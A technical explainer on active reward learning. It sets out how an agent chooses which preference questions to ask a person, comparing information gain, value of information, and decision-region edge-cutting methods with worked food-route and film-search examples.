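# Asking only the preference questions that could change a decision

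## Learning a reward by asking questions

In active reward learning, an agent (such as a robot or a game-playing program) learns what a person wants by asking them questions. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. Usually a programmer writes the reward function, the rule that scores states or behaviours by how much the person values them, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is not clear which function. A person who couldn't write that function can still watch two attempts and pick the better one. From enough such answers, the agent can infer a reward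 function and then plan with it.

Answers are scarce because each one takes a person's time. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that trained models to score language models' replies, spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each comparison, and a team of fewer than twenty finished 2,000 to 3,000 a week. An agent in training can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano and colleagues judged it impractical to have a person score all of it.

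### States, policies and return

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a robot that has four moves on a small grid to gather food for a person. The robot has a map of the grid but no information about the person's tastes.

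The return of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less:

$$G(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t)\right]$$

This sum runs over time steps. It can just as well run over states. Let $f^{\pi}(s)$ be the expected number of visits that policy $\pi$ pays to state $s$, with a visit at step $t$ counted as $\gamma^t$. Then each state contributes its visits times its reward, and

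$$G(\pi)=\sum_{s} f^{\pi}(s)\,r(s)=\langle f^{\pi}, r\rangle$$

The second form separates two unknowns, the vectors $f^{\pi}$ and $r$. Since $f^{\pi}$ depends on the policy and on how the world works, the agent can estimate it by running the policy, in simulation if necessary. Only $r$ has to come from the person.

A simplified food world with $\gamma=0.9$ has two possible routes. One reaches an apple after one move and a cherry after three, so its discounted visits are 0.9 and 0.729. If the person values the apple at 2, the cherry at 1 and empty squares at 0, this route's return is $0.9\times 2+0.729\times 1=2.529$. The other route reaches some corn after one move and the same cherry after three. If the person values the corn at 0, its return is 0.729.

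A grid can have a separate reward for every square, but a robot arm has a continuum of states, so much of the literature assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$. Here $\phi(s)$ lists measurable properties of the state, and $w$ holds the unknown weights, called the reward parameters. Learning the reward then means learning a short list of numbers. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates an arm that carries a utensil past a stove. The features that matter are the distance to the stove, the distance to a bystander, whether the utensil points at that bystander, and the clearance under an overhead rack. The reward also includes weights for a banana, a sponge and other clutter. The true value of these weights is zero, but the learner has no guarantee of that at the start.

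### Queries and noisy answers

A query is a question to the person about the reward. The simplest kind asks for a rating of one state, such as how good the apple is. A second kind asks for a rating of a whole trajectory, which is usually assumed to reflect the sum of the rewards along it. The most common kind shows two trajectories and asks which is better. Lindner and colleagues treat all of these as noisy readings of a weighted sum of state rewards. A rating puts weight 1 on each state it covers, and a comparison of two states puts $+1$ on one and $-1$ on the other. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulates six types of feedback, including demonstrations, in which the person shows the right behaviour, and corrections, in which the person improves on the agent's attempt.

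Comparisons became popular because researchers assumed people find them easier to give than absolute scores, and Christiano and colleagues found this to be true in some domains. Their contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds on average to judge each pair. But as Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, one choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, much less than a demonstration. A learner that relies on comparisons therefore has to choose them well.

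People also make mistakes, and they waver when two options are close. The standard way to allow for this is the Bradley-Terry model, also called the Boltzmann model of choice. Write $R(A)$ for the total reward of trajectory $A$. The probability that the person prefers $A$ to $B$ is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)}+e^{\beta R(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

If $\beta=1$ and $A$ is worth 2 more than $B$, the person picks $A$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})\approx 0.88$ and $B$, the worse option, about one time in eight. Only the difference in reward matters, much as the difference in Elo points between two chess players predicts who will win. The coefficient $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta=0$ they choose at random. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, they always pick the better option, and each answer becomes a hard constraint.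 For linear rewards, *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes this constraint as a plane that divides the space of possible weights and rules out those on one side.

The formula is a convenient assumption rather than a finding about how people choose. It implies that the error rate approaches zero as the gap between the options grows. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic and added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which lowers the 0.88 above to about 0.84. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists rival models of noisy choice and argues that accurate inference needs a richer account of human limits. Merker and colleagues object that the standard model has the person weigh every feature of both trajectories, when people attend to only a few at a time. They give each feature its own $\beta$ and set it to zero for features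 the person presumably ignored.

### From an answer to a posterior

The learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the reward functions it can represent. After each answer, it uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior. Suppose there are three possible reward functions for the apple and the corn, all equally probable at first. The learner asks which of the two the person would rather have, and the person answers "apple". With $\beta=1$, the update is as follows.

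| Candidate | Apple | Corn | Prior | Chance of the answer "apple" | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | 2 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.881 | 0.587 |
| $r_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| $r_3$ | 0 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.119 | 0.079 |

Each posterior value is the prior times the chance of the answer, divided by the total of those products, here 0.5. The answer raises the probability of $r_1$ and nearly rules out $r_3$. The probability of $r_2$ is unchanged, because a person indifferent between apple and corn would give this answer half the time. A second answer would update the probabilities in the same way, assuming people answer each question independently of the last. With continuous weights, the posterior is usually too hard to calculate exactly, so programs represent it with a few hundred or thousand sampled weight vectors, or use only the single best-fitting reward.

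Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is: $H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$, in bits. It is zero when one candidate has all the probability and highest when all are equally likely. In the example it starts at 1.585 bits and falls to 1.270 after the answer. The reply "corn" would have produced the mirror image of the table and the same fall. The information gain of a query is this fall averaged over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each is:

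$$I(r;y\mid q,\mathcal{D})=H(r\mid\mathcal{D})-\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(r\mid\mathcal{D},q,y)\big]$$

Here $q$ is the query, $y$ the answer and $\mathcal{D}$ the record of earlier queries and answers. For the apple-or-corn question the gain is 0.315 bits, well below the one-bit maximum, because the answer is noisy and one of the three candidates favors neither answer.

Bıyık and colleagues interpret the same quantity as the learner's uncertainty about what the person will answer, minus the uncertainty the person would still have when answering, averaged over the candidates. In the example that is $1-0.685$. A good question is one whose answer the learner cannot predict but the person can give with confidence. An older criterion, volume removal, rewarded only unpredictability, and Bıyık and colleagues proved that one of its optimal queries shows the same trajectory twice. In a less extreme case,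 a car learning a merging speed between 20 and 30 mph might ask whether its passenger prefers 24.9 or 25.1. In Bıyık and colleagues' user studies (15 people in simulation, 12 with a physical robot arm), participants rated the questions chosen by information gain as easier to answer.

### Choosing the next question

The learner chooses its questions in a loop. It assembles a set of candidate queries and scores each with an acquisition function, which uses the current posterior to rate how useful the query would be. It asks the person the top-scoring query and updates the posterior with the answer. Some systems plan after every answer and others only once the questions stop, where planning means computing a policy with a high return under the current estimate of the reward. Learners nearly always score queries by looking only one question ahead, because finding the best sequence of questions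 is computationally intractable in general. When the score is information gain, this approach isn't guaranteed to come close to the best sequence.

Acquisition functions differ in what they count as useful, and most of the disagreement in this field is about that choice. The usual baseline takes the query with the highest information gain about the reward parameters:

$$q^{*}=\arg\max_{q}\; I(w;y\mid q,\mathcal{D})$$

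In practice, the program samples weight vectors from the posterior and looks for a pair of trajectories on which each vector confidently predicts a preference but the vectors disagree. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proposed this criterion, expected information gain, in *Asking Easy Questions* for robots that learn from a person's choices. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) called it the state of the art in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, while trying to replace it. Merker and colleagues still use it in October 2026, with a better prior. For language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, lists it among the common choices, along with simpler scores such as the posterior variance of the difference in reward between two replies.

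The information criterion often saves questions. In the simulations of *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), random queries needed 958 answers to bring the error in predicted preferences down to 10%, while the criterion needed 563. The advantage shrank as the number of reward dimensions grew, and at the highest number tested the criterion did worse than random choice, so it is a less dependable baseline on large problems.

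The loop also needs a rule for when to stop. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each query's information gain, based for example on the time it takes to answer, and stop when no candidate query's gain exceeds its penalty. The rule is sound once the penalty is set, but setting it requires someone to decide how many seconds of a person's time one bit is worth, and a bit of information about the reward has no fixed value.

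### Two ways to grade the learner

How well has the learner done when the questions end? One measure compares the learned reward with the true one, typically by the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. The other looks at the behaviour that results. Regret is the return of the best policy minus the return of the policy chosen, with both measured by the true reward:

$$\text{regret}(\pi)=G(\pi^{*})-G(\pi)$$

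Simulated experiments can compute either one, because the experimenter wrote the true reward and hid it from the learner.

In the food example, expected regret is low after a single answer, even though the learner is still quite uncertain about the reward. Its average estimate is 1.51 for the apple and 0.49 for the corn, so it plans the route past the apple. This route has zero regret if $r_1$ is true, because it is the best route, and if $r_2$ is true, because the routes tie. If $r_3$ is true, the regret is $0.9\times 2=1.8$, but $r_3$ has a probability of 0.079, so the expected regret is about 0.14. The posterior still has 1.27 of the original 1.585 bits of entropy, and about 0.87 of the remaining bits concern whether $r_1$ or $r_2$ is the true reward. A learner that follows the baseline will keep asking questions to distinguish $r_1$ from $r_2$, although the apple route is a best choice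 under both.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes the same mismatch in the method as a whole, where the learner fits its reward to people's comparisons of trajectories but then uses that reward to train an agent. Christiano and colleagues had already written in 2017 that queries should ideally be chosen by their expected value of information, meaning how much an answer is expected to improve the decision, but they left the idea to later work. The baseline and its rivals therefore differ over whether questions should aim to learn the reward or only what to do.

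## Why a learner need not identify the whole reward

The agent needs the reward function to choose a policy, and many different reward functions lead to the same policy. Answering a question takes a person time and effort, which is wasted if the answer could not change the choice of policy, however much it would teach the agent about the reward. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with their food-gathering robot, whose map has an apple, some corn, a cherry and a pear. Both of the routes that could turn out best pass the cherry, and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

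The idea predates its use in robotics and comes from preference elicitation, in which a program questions a user before recommending something. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, observed that a program can usually find the best decision without fully knowing the user's preferences. For example, the program doesn't need to know the utility of an outcome (the value the user places on it) if that outcome can't happen in the current situation.

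The least controversial part of the argument is that answering questions burdens people, and not only by taking their time. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) reports that people need training before they can answer questions about utility, that many still contradict themselves, and that they tire. An unnecessary question can therefore make later answers worse.

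### Rewards that recommend the same behaviour

Multiplying a reward function by a positive number is the simplest way to change it without changing which policy is best. If every reward doubles, the return of every policy doubles, so the same policy still has the highest return.

A less obvious change comes from reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards during training to guide the agent. Attach to each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

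$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Suppose the apple's square has a potential of 10, every other square has a potential of 0, and $\gamma=0.9$. Stepping onto the apple's square adds 9 to the reward. Stepping off it one move later subtracts 10, which discounting reduces to 9, so the two cancel. If the robot stays on the square instead, it loses 1 per move forever, and the discounted total of those losses is also 9. Over any complete run, the added terms sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, whatever the policy. The apple route from the earlier example still has a return of 2.529, although anyone who read the new reward function would conclude that the person strongly likes reaching apples and strongly dislikes leaving them.

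*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that shaping of this form preserves the best policy. It also proved that any other change, except a positive linear transformation, can make the agent choose a worse policy unless more is known about the environment. A programmer who added the bonus of 9 but forgot the penalty of 10 might get a robot that steps on and off the apple's square forever. The paper traced some well-known bugs in shaping to added rewards that did not come from a potential.

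A learner usually does know something about its environment, and then far more reward functions agree on which actions are best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the complete set of reward changes that keep the same actions optimal in a known environment. The new rewards can give each state any long-run value, as long as the actions that were best before achieve exactly that value and all others achieve less, by any amount. In the simplified food world, the choice depends only on whether the apple is worth more than the corn. The robot goes past the apple whether the apple and corn are worth 2 and 0 or 100 and 99, and whatever the cherry is worth.

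### What no amount of feedback can reveal

If two reward functions would produce the same answers to every possible query of some type, a learner cannot tell them apart using that type of feedback, however many questions it asks. This is called partial identifiability. Skalse and colleagues worked out which differences remain hidden for several types of feedback, assuming unlimited data and people who answer exactly as the learner's model predicts.

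| Type of feedback | What it can never reveal |
|---|---|
| Exact total reward of complete trajectories | Shaping with a potential of zero at every starting state; rewards for moves the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state; rewards for moves the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Only the rewards for impossible moves |
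| Error-free comparisons of complete trajectories | Everything that noisy comparisons of them hide, and also the scale of the reward |
| Demonstrations by a person who errs as in the Boltzmann model | All potential-based shaping; how an action's average reward divides among its chance outcomes; rewards for moves the agent can never reach |
| Demonstrations by a person who always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the person visits |

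Comparing fragments reveals more about the reward than comparing complete trajectories, because a fragment can stop partway. A person's comparisons of single moves would reveal the bonus of 9 for stepping onto the apple's square, but over a complete run that bonus cancels.

Oddly, noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones. In the Boltzmann model with $\beta=1$, someone who picks the apple over the corn 88% of the time shows that the apple is worth about 2 more. Someone who never errs picks the apple every time, whether the gap is 0.1 or 10. The extra information is only as reliable as the noise model. If $\beta$ is unknown, doubling the reward and halving $\beta$ predicts the same answers, so the answers don't reveal the reward's scale.

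A learner need not distinguish between reward functions that fit the feedback equally well if they all recommend the same policy. Skalse and colleagues found that this holds for most types of feedback when the agent computes an optimal policy and uses it in the environment where it learned. The exception is error-free comparisons in an environment with chance events. Suppose a person always prefers the cherry to the apple and the apple to the corn. One path leads to the apple for certain, and another leads to the cherry or the corn with equal probability. If the cherry, apple and corn are worth 10, 1 and 0, the risky path is better, but if they are worth 2, 1.5 and 0, the safe path is better. The ranking is the same in both cases, so comparisons between definite outcomes can't settle the choice. A comparison that includes a gamble can settle it. Elicitation researchers have long used the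 standard gamble, in which the person chooses between a certain outcome and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst with probability $1-p$.

These results show that full identification is often impossible, but they don't by themselves show that learners waste questions. If two reward functions predict the same answers, no answer changes their relative odds, so a learner that maximizes information gain gains nothing by trying to separate them. A learner wastes questions on distinctions that answers can reveal but that don't affect the policy, such as the exact value of the cherry.

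### What an answer is worth

To find those distinctions, the learner needs a score that measures improvement in the decision. Before it asks anything, the best it can do is choose the policy with the highest expected return. After an answer $y$, it can choose again. The value of information of a query $q$ is the average improvement:

$$\mathrm{VOI}(q)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}[G(\pi)\mid\mathcal{D},q,y]\Big]-\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}[G(\pi)\mid\mathcal{D}]$$

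The expected value of an answer is never negative, because the learner can ignore the answer. It is zero when one policy is best whatever the person replies. It is in the same units as the return, so the learner can subtract the person's effort in answering from it, once someone has expressed that effort in those units.

Suppose policy A returns 5, and policy B returns 8 or 0 with equal probability. B's expected return is 4, so a learner that asks nothing chooses A and gets 5. If it first asks which return B gives, it will choose B half the time and get 8, and otherwise choose A and get 5. The average is 6.5, so asking raises the expected return by 1.5.

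Suppose both policies also collect a cherry, which could have any of 64 equally likely values. The cherry adds the same amount to both returns whatever its value, so asking about it is worth 0. A learner that maximizes information gain would still ask about the cherry first, because an exact answer gives 6 bits of information, while the answer about B gives 1 bit.

Noise can make a relevant question worthless. If the person's answer about B is right 80% of the time, the question's value falls from 1.5 to 0.7. At 62.5% or below, the value is zero, because B's expected payment after a favourable answer is at most 5. An answer that is right 60% of the time still gives about 0.03 bits of information but can't improve the decision.

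Chajewska and colleagues took this measure from Howard's 1966 information value theory and used it to choose questions about utility. Their program asks whether an outcome's utility is above some threshold $p$, in the form of a standard gamble. They proved that when outcomes have independent utilities, the most valuable threshold is always a point where two strategies tie. If B's payment could be anything from 0 to 8 with equal probability, a learner maximising information gain would ask "is it more than 4?", which splits the range in half and is worth 0.5. The question "is it more than 5?" carries slightly less information but is worth 0.56, because the choice changes at 5.

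One experiment applied the method to prenatal diagnosis, where a woman chooses between no test and two tests that differ in accuracy and risk of miscarriage. The model had 108 outcomes and used the utilities of 51 pregnant women from an earlier study. The program learned a prior from four fifths of the women and simulated interviews with the rest, stopping when the expected loss from its current recommendation fell below a threshold. With the looser of two thresholds, it asked 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age, and the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The worst loss was 0.28, so at least one recommendation was still poor. With the stricter threshold, the program asked 5.9 to 9 questions on average and the worst loss fell to 0.087. The sample is small, but the results show that a real decision can require knowing only a small part of a large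 utility function.

### Questions that are worthless alone

Chajewska and colleagues' program looks only one question ahead, as they acknowledge, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose again that A is worth 5, but B is now worth 8 if the answers to two independent yes-or-no questions agree, and 0 otherwise. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. After one answer, the chance that the two will agree is still one half, so B is still worth 4 on average and the learner still chooses A. Either question alone is therefore worth 0, but together they reveal B's value and are worth 1.5. A learner that stops when no single question has value will ask nothing and choose A.

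The argument for decision-relevant questions therefore has to account for later answers. A question is wasted if its answer could not change the choice even in combination with them. Measuring information gain about the reward parameters avoids dismissing the first question too early, because its answer provides a full bit about them. Measuring information gain about which policy is best does not avoid this mistake, because the first answer alone provides no information about the best policy.

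Boutilier gives a less contrived case with seven outcomes. Six form a ring, and the user loves two neighbouring outcomes in it and cares little for the other four. The program doesn't know which pair the user loves. The seventh outcome is a safe option worth about 0.75. For each neighbouring pair, the program has a decision that produces one or the other with equal probability. If it asks about one outcome and learns that the user loves it, two pairs remain possible, and the best risky decision has an expected utility of 0.725, just under the safe option. No single answer can change the recommendation, so the one-step method recommends the safe outcome without asking anything. Yet two or three questions can identify the pair and raise the utility to about 0.95, with a penalty of only 0.02 per question.

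Boutilier's remedy was to plan the whole interview. He treated it as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision process in which the agent can't see the true state directly. The hidden state is the user's utility function, and at each step the program either asks a question or makes its final decision. Leaving out discounting, the value of a posterior $P$ is

$$V(P)=\max\Big\{\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_{P}[G(\pi)],\;\max_{q}\big(-c(q)+\mathbb{E}_{y}[V(P_{y})]\big)\Big\}$$

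where $c(q)$ is the cost of the question and $P_y$ is the posterior after the answer $y$. If each question in the two-answer example costs 0.5, the pair brings the learner to $6.5-1=5.5$, which beats the 5 from choosing A at once, so it asks.

$V$ is hard to compute. Even with four outcomes and six decisions, Boutilier's program needed more than three hours of advance computation on a computer of the time. It could then choose a question in a fraction of a second, but its approximation of $V$ was so rough that it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. Looking a fixed number of steps ahead takes less computation, but it can still miss the value of a longer series of questions. For example, if B paid 8 only when an even number of three answers were yes, every pair of questions would be worthless too.

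A learner can at least detect that it may be in the trap. Its expected regret is the most that any set of questions could be worth, since full knowledge of the reward would remove all of that regret. In the two-answer example, choosing A has an expected regret of 1.5, while each question has a value of 0. A large gap between these numbers means that no single question is useful, even though the learner still has more to learn. Under the stopping rule of Chajewska and colleagues, which uses expected loss, the learner would correctly continue, but their method for choosing questions would not help it decide what to ask.

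### When someone wants the reward itself

The argument assumes that the reward matters only for choosing behaviour, which is sometimes false. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two goals for a learner that infers rewards from demonstrations. The learner may need to produce a policy that performs well, or to learn the reward for its own sake, as when researchers study what motivates mice in a maze or what drivers prefer. A learner that only needs a policy may have no further use for demonstrations in a state once it knows that one action there is worse than another. A researcher studying motives may still want to know how much worse, and why, so the argument doesn't apply and information gain about the reward is the better score. The paper offers a separate acquisition function for each goal.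 But partial identifiability still limits what the researcher can claim. A mouse's behaviour alone can't distinguish a reward for water from a shaped version of the same reward, so the researcher can only report a set of possible motives.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) criticizes the common practice of auditing a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. If the policy behaves badly, the auditor can't tell whether the reward is wrong or the training failed, and the result depends heavily on the test environment. Unlike a learner that only has to make a decision, an auditor who compares reward functions directly has reason to ask about the cherry, because a learner that never asked about it will report a value that comes mostly from its prior. But the auditor still doesn't need every number. EPIC, a distance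 between reward functions that Ellis and colleagues use as one of their measures for selecting questions, ignores differences that never affect the optimal policy, such as scaling and shaping. And if the audit has to end in a verdict for one particular use, the original argument applies to that verdict, so a question is worth asking if it could turn approval into rejection.

Reuse is the most awkward case, because it is one of the main reasons to learn a reward instead of learning a policy directly from the answers. Lindner and colleagues prefer a reward model partly because policies tend to transfer poorly to new environments, yet their robot saves questions by never asking about the cherry. On a map where only one route passes the cherry, its value could determine which route is best. The learner still need not identify the whole reward if the designer can list the future tasks. It can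 average the value of information over those tasks, which weights the cherry by how often it will matter. The learner can safely skip fewer questions when the designer knows less about the future tasks.

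## Grouping reward functions by the decision they recommend

Some questions help only in combination. A learner can find them without planning the whole interview if it has a finite list of candidate reward functions and people answer without error. The learner groups the candidates by the decision they recommend and asks questions that separate candidates with different recommendations.

*Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) describes the general method. Each decision has a decision region, which contains every candidate reward function for which that decision is good enough. Each candidate predicts an answer to every question, so a person's answer eliminates the candidates that predicted a different one. The learner stops once a single region contains all the remaining candidates. It may not know the true reward function, but it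 has a decision that is good enough for every remaining candidate.

In the earlier example with an apple route and a corn route, $r_1$ is in the apple route's region and $r_3$ is in the corn route's. The reward function $r_2$ values the two foods equally, so it is in both regions. If an answer eliminates $r_3$, no more questions are needed, because $r_1$ and $r_2$ are both in the apple route's region.

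### Three versions of the problem

In the Optimal Decision Tree problem, every candidate has a region to itself, so the learner has to identify the true reward. With generalized binary search, the learner asks the question expected to eliminate the most probability, which for yes-or-no questions is also the one with the highest information gain. The average number of questions is at most the minimum times a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

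In the Equivalence Class Determination problem, a region can contain many candidates, but no two regions overlap. Golovin, Krause and Ray showed in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) that binary search can do very badly on this problem. Suppose there are 100 equally likely candidates, of which 99 recommend decision A and one recommends decision B. Each question asks whether one particular candidate is the true one. Asking about the candidate that recommends B settles the decision in one question. But every question eliminates the same amount of probability on average, so binary search may leave that one until last, and would then need about 50 questions on average.

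Javdani and colleagues introduced the Decision Region Determination problem, in which regions can overlap because several decisions may suit the same reward. The other two problems are special cases of it.

### Cutting edges

For regions that don't overlap, Golovin and colleagues proposed an algorithm called equivalence class edge cutting, or EC². It works as follows.

1. Draw a point for each candidate, and an edge between every two candidates that recommend different decisions. Candidates that agree need no edge, because the learner has no reason to tell them apart.
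2. Give each edge a weight equal to the product of its two candidates' probabilities.
3. Score each question. An answer cuts an edge if it eliminates the candidate at either end. The score is the total weight that the question cuts, averaged over its possible answers and divided by the cost of asking.
4. Ask the question with the highest score, remove the edges that the answer cuts, and repeat until none remain.

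Suppose the learner doesn't know three things about a person: whether they prefer the apple to the corn, whether they like cherries, and whether they like pears. This gives eight possible reward functions, written as three bits from 000 to 111, all equally likely. The right route depends only on the first bit, the preference between apple and corn. But asking about any one of the bits halves the candidates, so the three questions tie on information gain, at one bit each.

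Edge cutting does distinguish the three questions. Four candidates recommend the apple route and four the corn route, so the graph has $4\times4=16$ edges of equal weight. The apple-or-corn question eliminates all four candidates on one side and cuts all 16 edges. The cherry question eliminates two candidates on each side, which leaves $2\times2=4$ edges, so it cuts 12, as does the pear question. The learner asks the apple-or-corn question and then stops. If it had chosen questions at random, it would have needed two on average to settle the route.

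The cherry question scores 12 out of 16, even though its answer can't affect the route, because eliminating any candidate that still has an edge raises the score. This can mislead the learner when questions differ in cost. If the apple-or-corn question cost 1.5 times as much as the others, it would cut only 10.7 edges per unit of cost. The learner would then ask about the cherry first, then the pear, then the apple and the corn, at a total cost of 3.5 instead of 1.5.

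But this also lets the learner find questions that are useful only together. In the earlier example, where policy B was the better choice only if two yes-or-no answers agreed, neither question had any value of information by itself. Each policy is recommended for two of the four possible pairs of answers, so the graph has four edges. Asking either question rules out one pair for each policy and cuts three edges, and asking the other then cuts the last one.

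Golovin and colleagues proved that this advantage can be very large. One instance of their construction has 1,024 classes, each with two candidates labeled 0 and 1. One question reveals the true candidate's label, and ten others each reveal whether one binary digit of its class number equals that label. None of these 11 questions changes the probability of any class on its own, but together they identify the class. One-step value of information and information gain about the decision both score a question only by its immediate effect on the class probabilities. A learner using either one will therefore ignore these questions and check the classes one at a time, which takes about 512 questions on average, compared with 11 for edge cutting.

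### Hyperedges for overlapping regions

When regions overlap, comparing candidates in pairs is not enough. Suppose a person is allergic to exactly one of three foods, the apple, the corn or the cherry, and each of three routes gathers a different one. A route is good enough if it avoids the allergen, so the apple route is safe for someone allergic to corn or to cherries. Any two of the three candidate allergies share a safe route in this way, so the graph has no edges and the learner would stop without asking anything, even though no route is safe for all three.

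Javdani and colleagues solved this with hyperedges, which can join more than two points. Their algorithm, Hyperedge Cutting (HEC), first merges candidates that belong to exactly the same regions into subregions. It then lists every group of $k$ subregions, with repeats allowed, that doesn't fit inside a single region. Each group is a hyperedge, and its weight is the product of the subregions' probabilities. Eliminating candidates lowers this weight, and the hyperedge disappears once any of its subregions is empty. The learner asks the question it expects to remove the most weight.

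Javdani and colleagues proved that, if $k$ is large enough, no hyperedges remain exactly when one region contains all the remaining candidates. It is enough to set $k$ to one more than the largest number of regions that any candidate belongs to. In the allergy example, each candidate belongs to two regions, so $k=3$, and a single hyperedge joins all three candidates. Either answer to "are you allergic to apples?" removes this hyperedge. If the person says yes, the corn route is safe, and if they say no, the apple route is safe. When regions don't overlap, $k=2$ and the method reduces to ordinary edge cutting.

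### What the guarantee says

Both algorithms look only one question ahead, but they have a guarantee because their scores are adaptive submodular. This means they have a form of diminishing returns, in which a question's expected score never rises as other answers come in. A low-scoring question therefore can't become crucial later, which limits how much a learner loses by always asking the highest-scoring one. In the example with two yes-or-no answers, each question cuts three edges if the learner asks it first and one if it comes second. Value of information isn't adaptive submodular, since the second question's value in that example rises from 0 to 1.5 after the first answer.

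Let $C(\pi)$ be the average number of questions that a questioning strategy $\pi$ needs, $\pi^*$ the best possible strategy, and $p_{\min}$ the prior probability of the least likely candidate. Javdani and colleagues give this bound:

$$C(\pi_{\mathrm{HEC}})\le\Big(k\ln\frac{1}{p_{\min}}+1\Big)\,C(\pi^{*})$$

With eight equally likely candidates and $k=2$, the factor is about 5.2, so the bound gives very little information when there are only three questions to ask. It is more informative for long lists, because multiplying the number of equally likely candidates by 1,000 adds only about 14 to the factor. No efficient algorithm can improve on logarithmic growth, even for regions that don't overlap, unless P = NP.

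The constant in the formula is less certain. The proof relies on a general theorem from Golovin and Krause's *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010), and other researchers later found an error in that theorem's proof. *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan, 2022) proves a version with a factor four times as large, which for HEC gives $4(k\ln(1/p_{\min})+1)$. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) shows that the original theorem is false, using a case where the one-step strategy exceeds the theorem's bound by a factor of at least 1.3. That case isn't about decision regions, so HEC may still meet its original bound, and the bound grows logarithmically either way.

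### Finding a film and pushing a button

Javdani and colleagues tested HEC on a search for a film that a user has in mind. They used ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people to place each film in a ten-dimensional space, where films with similar ratings lie close together. They then grouped the films into clusters and assigned each film to its nearest few clusters. Each question asked which of two films was closer to the target, and the simulated users always answered correctly. The search ended when one cluster contained every film that still fit the answers, because any film from a cluster containing the target was acceptable.

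All the methods below used this stopping rule, so the table compares only how well they chose questions. Each entry is the average number of questions asked.

| Method | 8 clusters, 2 per film | 12 clusters, 4 per film |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperedge cutting | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Edge cutting, with each film assigned at random to one of its clusters | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Binary search for the exact film | 8.5 | 7.4 |
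| One-step value of information | 10.3 | 8.8 |

HEC needed about a fifth fewer questions than binary search in the first setting and more than a quarter fewer in the second, where the regions overlapped more.

In the other experiment, a robot hand had to push a button on a microwave oven without knowing exactly where the oven was. There were 2,000 candidate positions and 50 possible pushes, each of which would work for some positions. Instead of asking questions, the robot could choose among 150 test movements that stopped when the hand touched something. Over 1,000 trials, HEC needed fewer tests than edge cutting or binary search, but one-step value of information did as well as HEC. Javdani and colleagues think this is because two or three tests were usually enough, so it mattered little how tests worked in combination. The simpler one-step score may therefore be good enough for short interviews.

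### Weights that share a path

*Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2019) applies the idea to a robot that drives around an industrial site. Users mark areas to avoid, one-way roads and speed limits on a map, but they don't say how much each rule matters. The robot must learn a weight for each rule to trade violations against travel time. Wilde and colleagues call the set of all weights that lead to the same best path an equivalence region.

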